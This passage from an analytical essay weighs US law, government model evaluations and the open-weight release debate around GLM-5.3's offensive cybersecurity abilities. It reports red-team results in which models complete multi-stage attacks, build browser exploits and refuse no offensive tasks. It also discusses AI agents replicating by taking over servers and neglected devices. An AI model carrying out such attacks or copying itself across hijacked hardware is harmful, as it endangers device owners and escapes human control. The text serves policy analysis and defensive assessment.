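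American law punishes people who release malware. Robert Morris, a student who released a worm in 1988, was the first person a jury convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and he received probation and a fine. The threat of prosecution probably deters many individuals who would otherwise experiment, as long as they expect to get caught. It deters foreign criminal groups less, and state-backed teams hardly at all.

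The federal government has contributed mainly by testing models. CAISI says the administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models. In 2025, it found that the best American model solved over 20% more cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's best model. On 17 September 2026, CAISI published an assessment describing GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity to date and about four months behind the leading American systems, The Straits Times reports.

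That estimate is shorter than Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months for the same model. Neither estimate captures the whole gap. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. It refused none of the offensive tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment. The tests were not identical, but they suggest that open-weight models remain well behind on long attacks, which resemble replication more closely than short exercises do.

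CAISI's assessment came about three weeks after the end of Z.ai's planned delay, too late to affect the release. At that point, an assessment mainly helps defenders judge how urgently they need to prepare. Assessing a model before publication would be more useful, and the joint test of Kimi K3 shows that this is possible. But the developer has to cooperate, and the American government has limited influence over a company such as Z.ai, which is based in Beijing and listed in Hong Kong.

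### The dispute over open release

People who favour capability limits think developers should not publish the weights of models above a certain level of danger, at least until lasting safeguards exist. Their best argument is that a developer cannot undo publication if a model turns out to be dangerous, whereas it can still publish a withheld model later if it turns out to be harmless.

Fasano and colleagues apply this reasoning to GLM-5.3. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts. Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted because of that ability, succeeded in 56 of 410. Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3's release significantly increased the capabilities available to malicious actors, but accept that defenders can use the model too.

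Advocates of open models reply that if a comparable model will be available within months, withholding this one mostly disadvantages people who obey the rules, including small companies and researchers who would never qualify for a restricted programme. They can also point to commercial interests. Tom's Hardware observes that closed developers are losing customers to cheaper open-weight models and that Anthropic is considering a stock market listing, although the site calls any link to Anthropic's warnings speculation. Such interests are a good reason to check a company's tests, and in this case CAISI and Irregular have independently confirmed that GLM-5.3 is unusually capable.

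Tom's Hardware also argues that GLM-5.3 costs too much for most attackers to run. It calculates that generating 100 million tokens on eight rented H200 processors would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422. This probably overstates the time and cost, because it assumes that the processors produce only 100 tokens per second in total, whereas a server of that size can usually handle many requests at once. AISI paid about $6 for each cybersecurity task that the similar GLM-5.2 solved reliably.

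The argument is much stronger for replication, because an agent that carries its own copy of GLM-5.3 has to take over such a server for every new copy. The largest open-weight models are therefore more worrying as tools for human attackers, or as directors of smaller agents, than as replicators themselves. A limit on only the most capable models would not cover the smaller models that are most likely to replicate.

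Much of the disagreement is about whether defenders gain as much from a release as attackers do. A large company with security staff may well gain more than attackers, because it can use the model to find and fix flaws in its own code. But the owner of a neglected camera or television box will not run an open-weight model to look for flaws, and often no longer receives updates from the manufacturer. Replicating agents would also be most likely to persist on these devices. The case for openness is therefore weaker for replication than for cybersecurity in general, and it would weaken further if tests showed that fine-tuning makes small models reliable replicators.

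Such a finding would justify withholding a small model that was clearly ahead of every other open-weight model of its size, but would do little to justify withholding one if an equally capable model is already on thousands of computers. Developers can't tell which case applies without running the test, and neither European Union nor United States law specifically requires them to run it on a small model.
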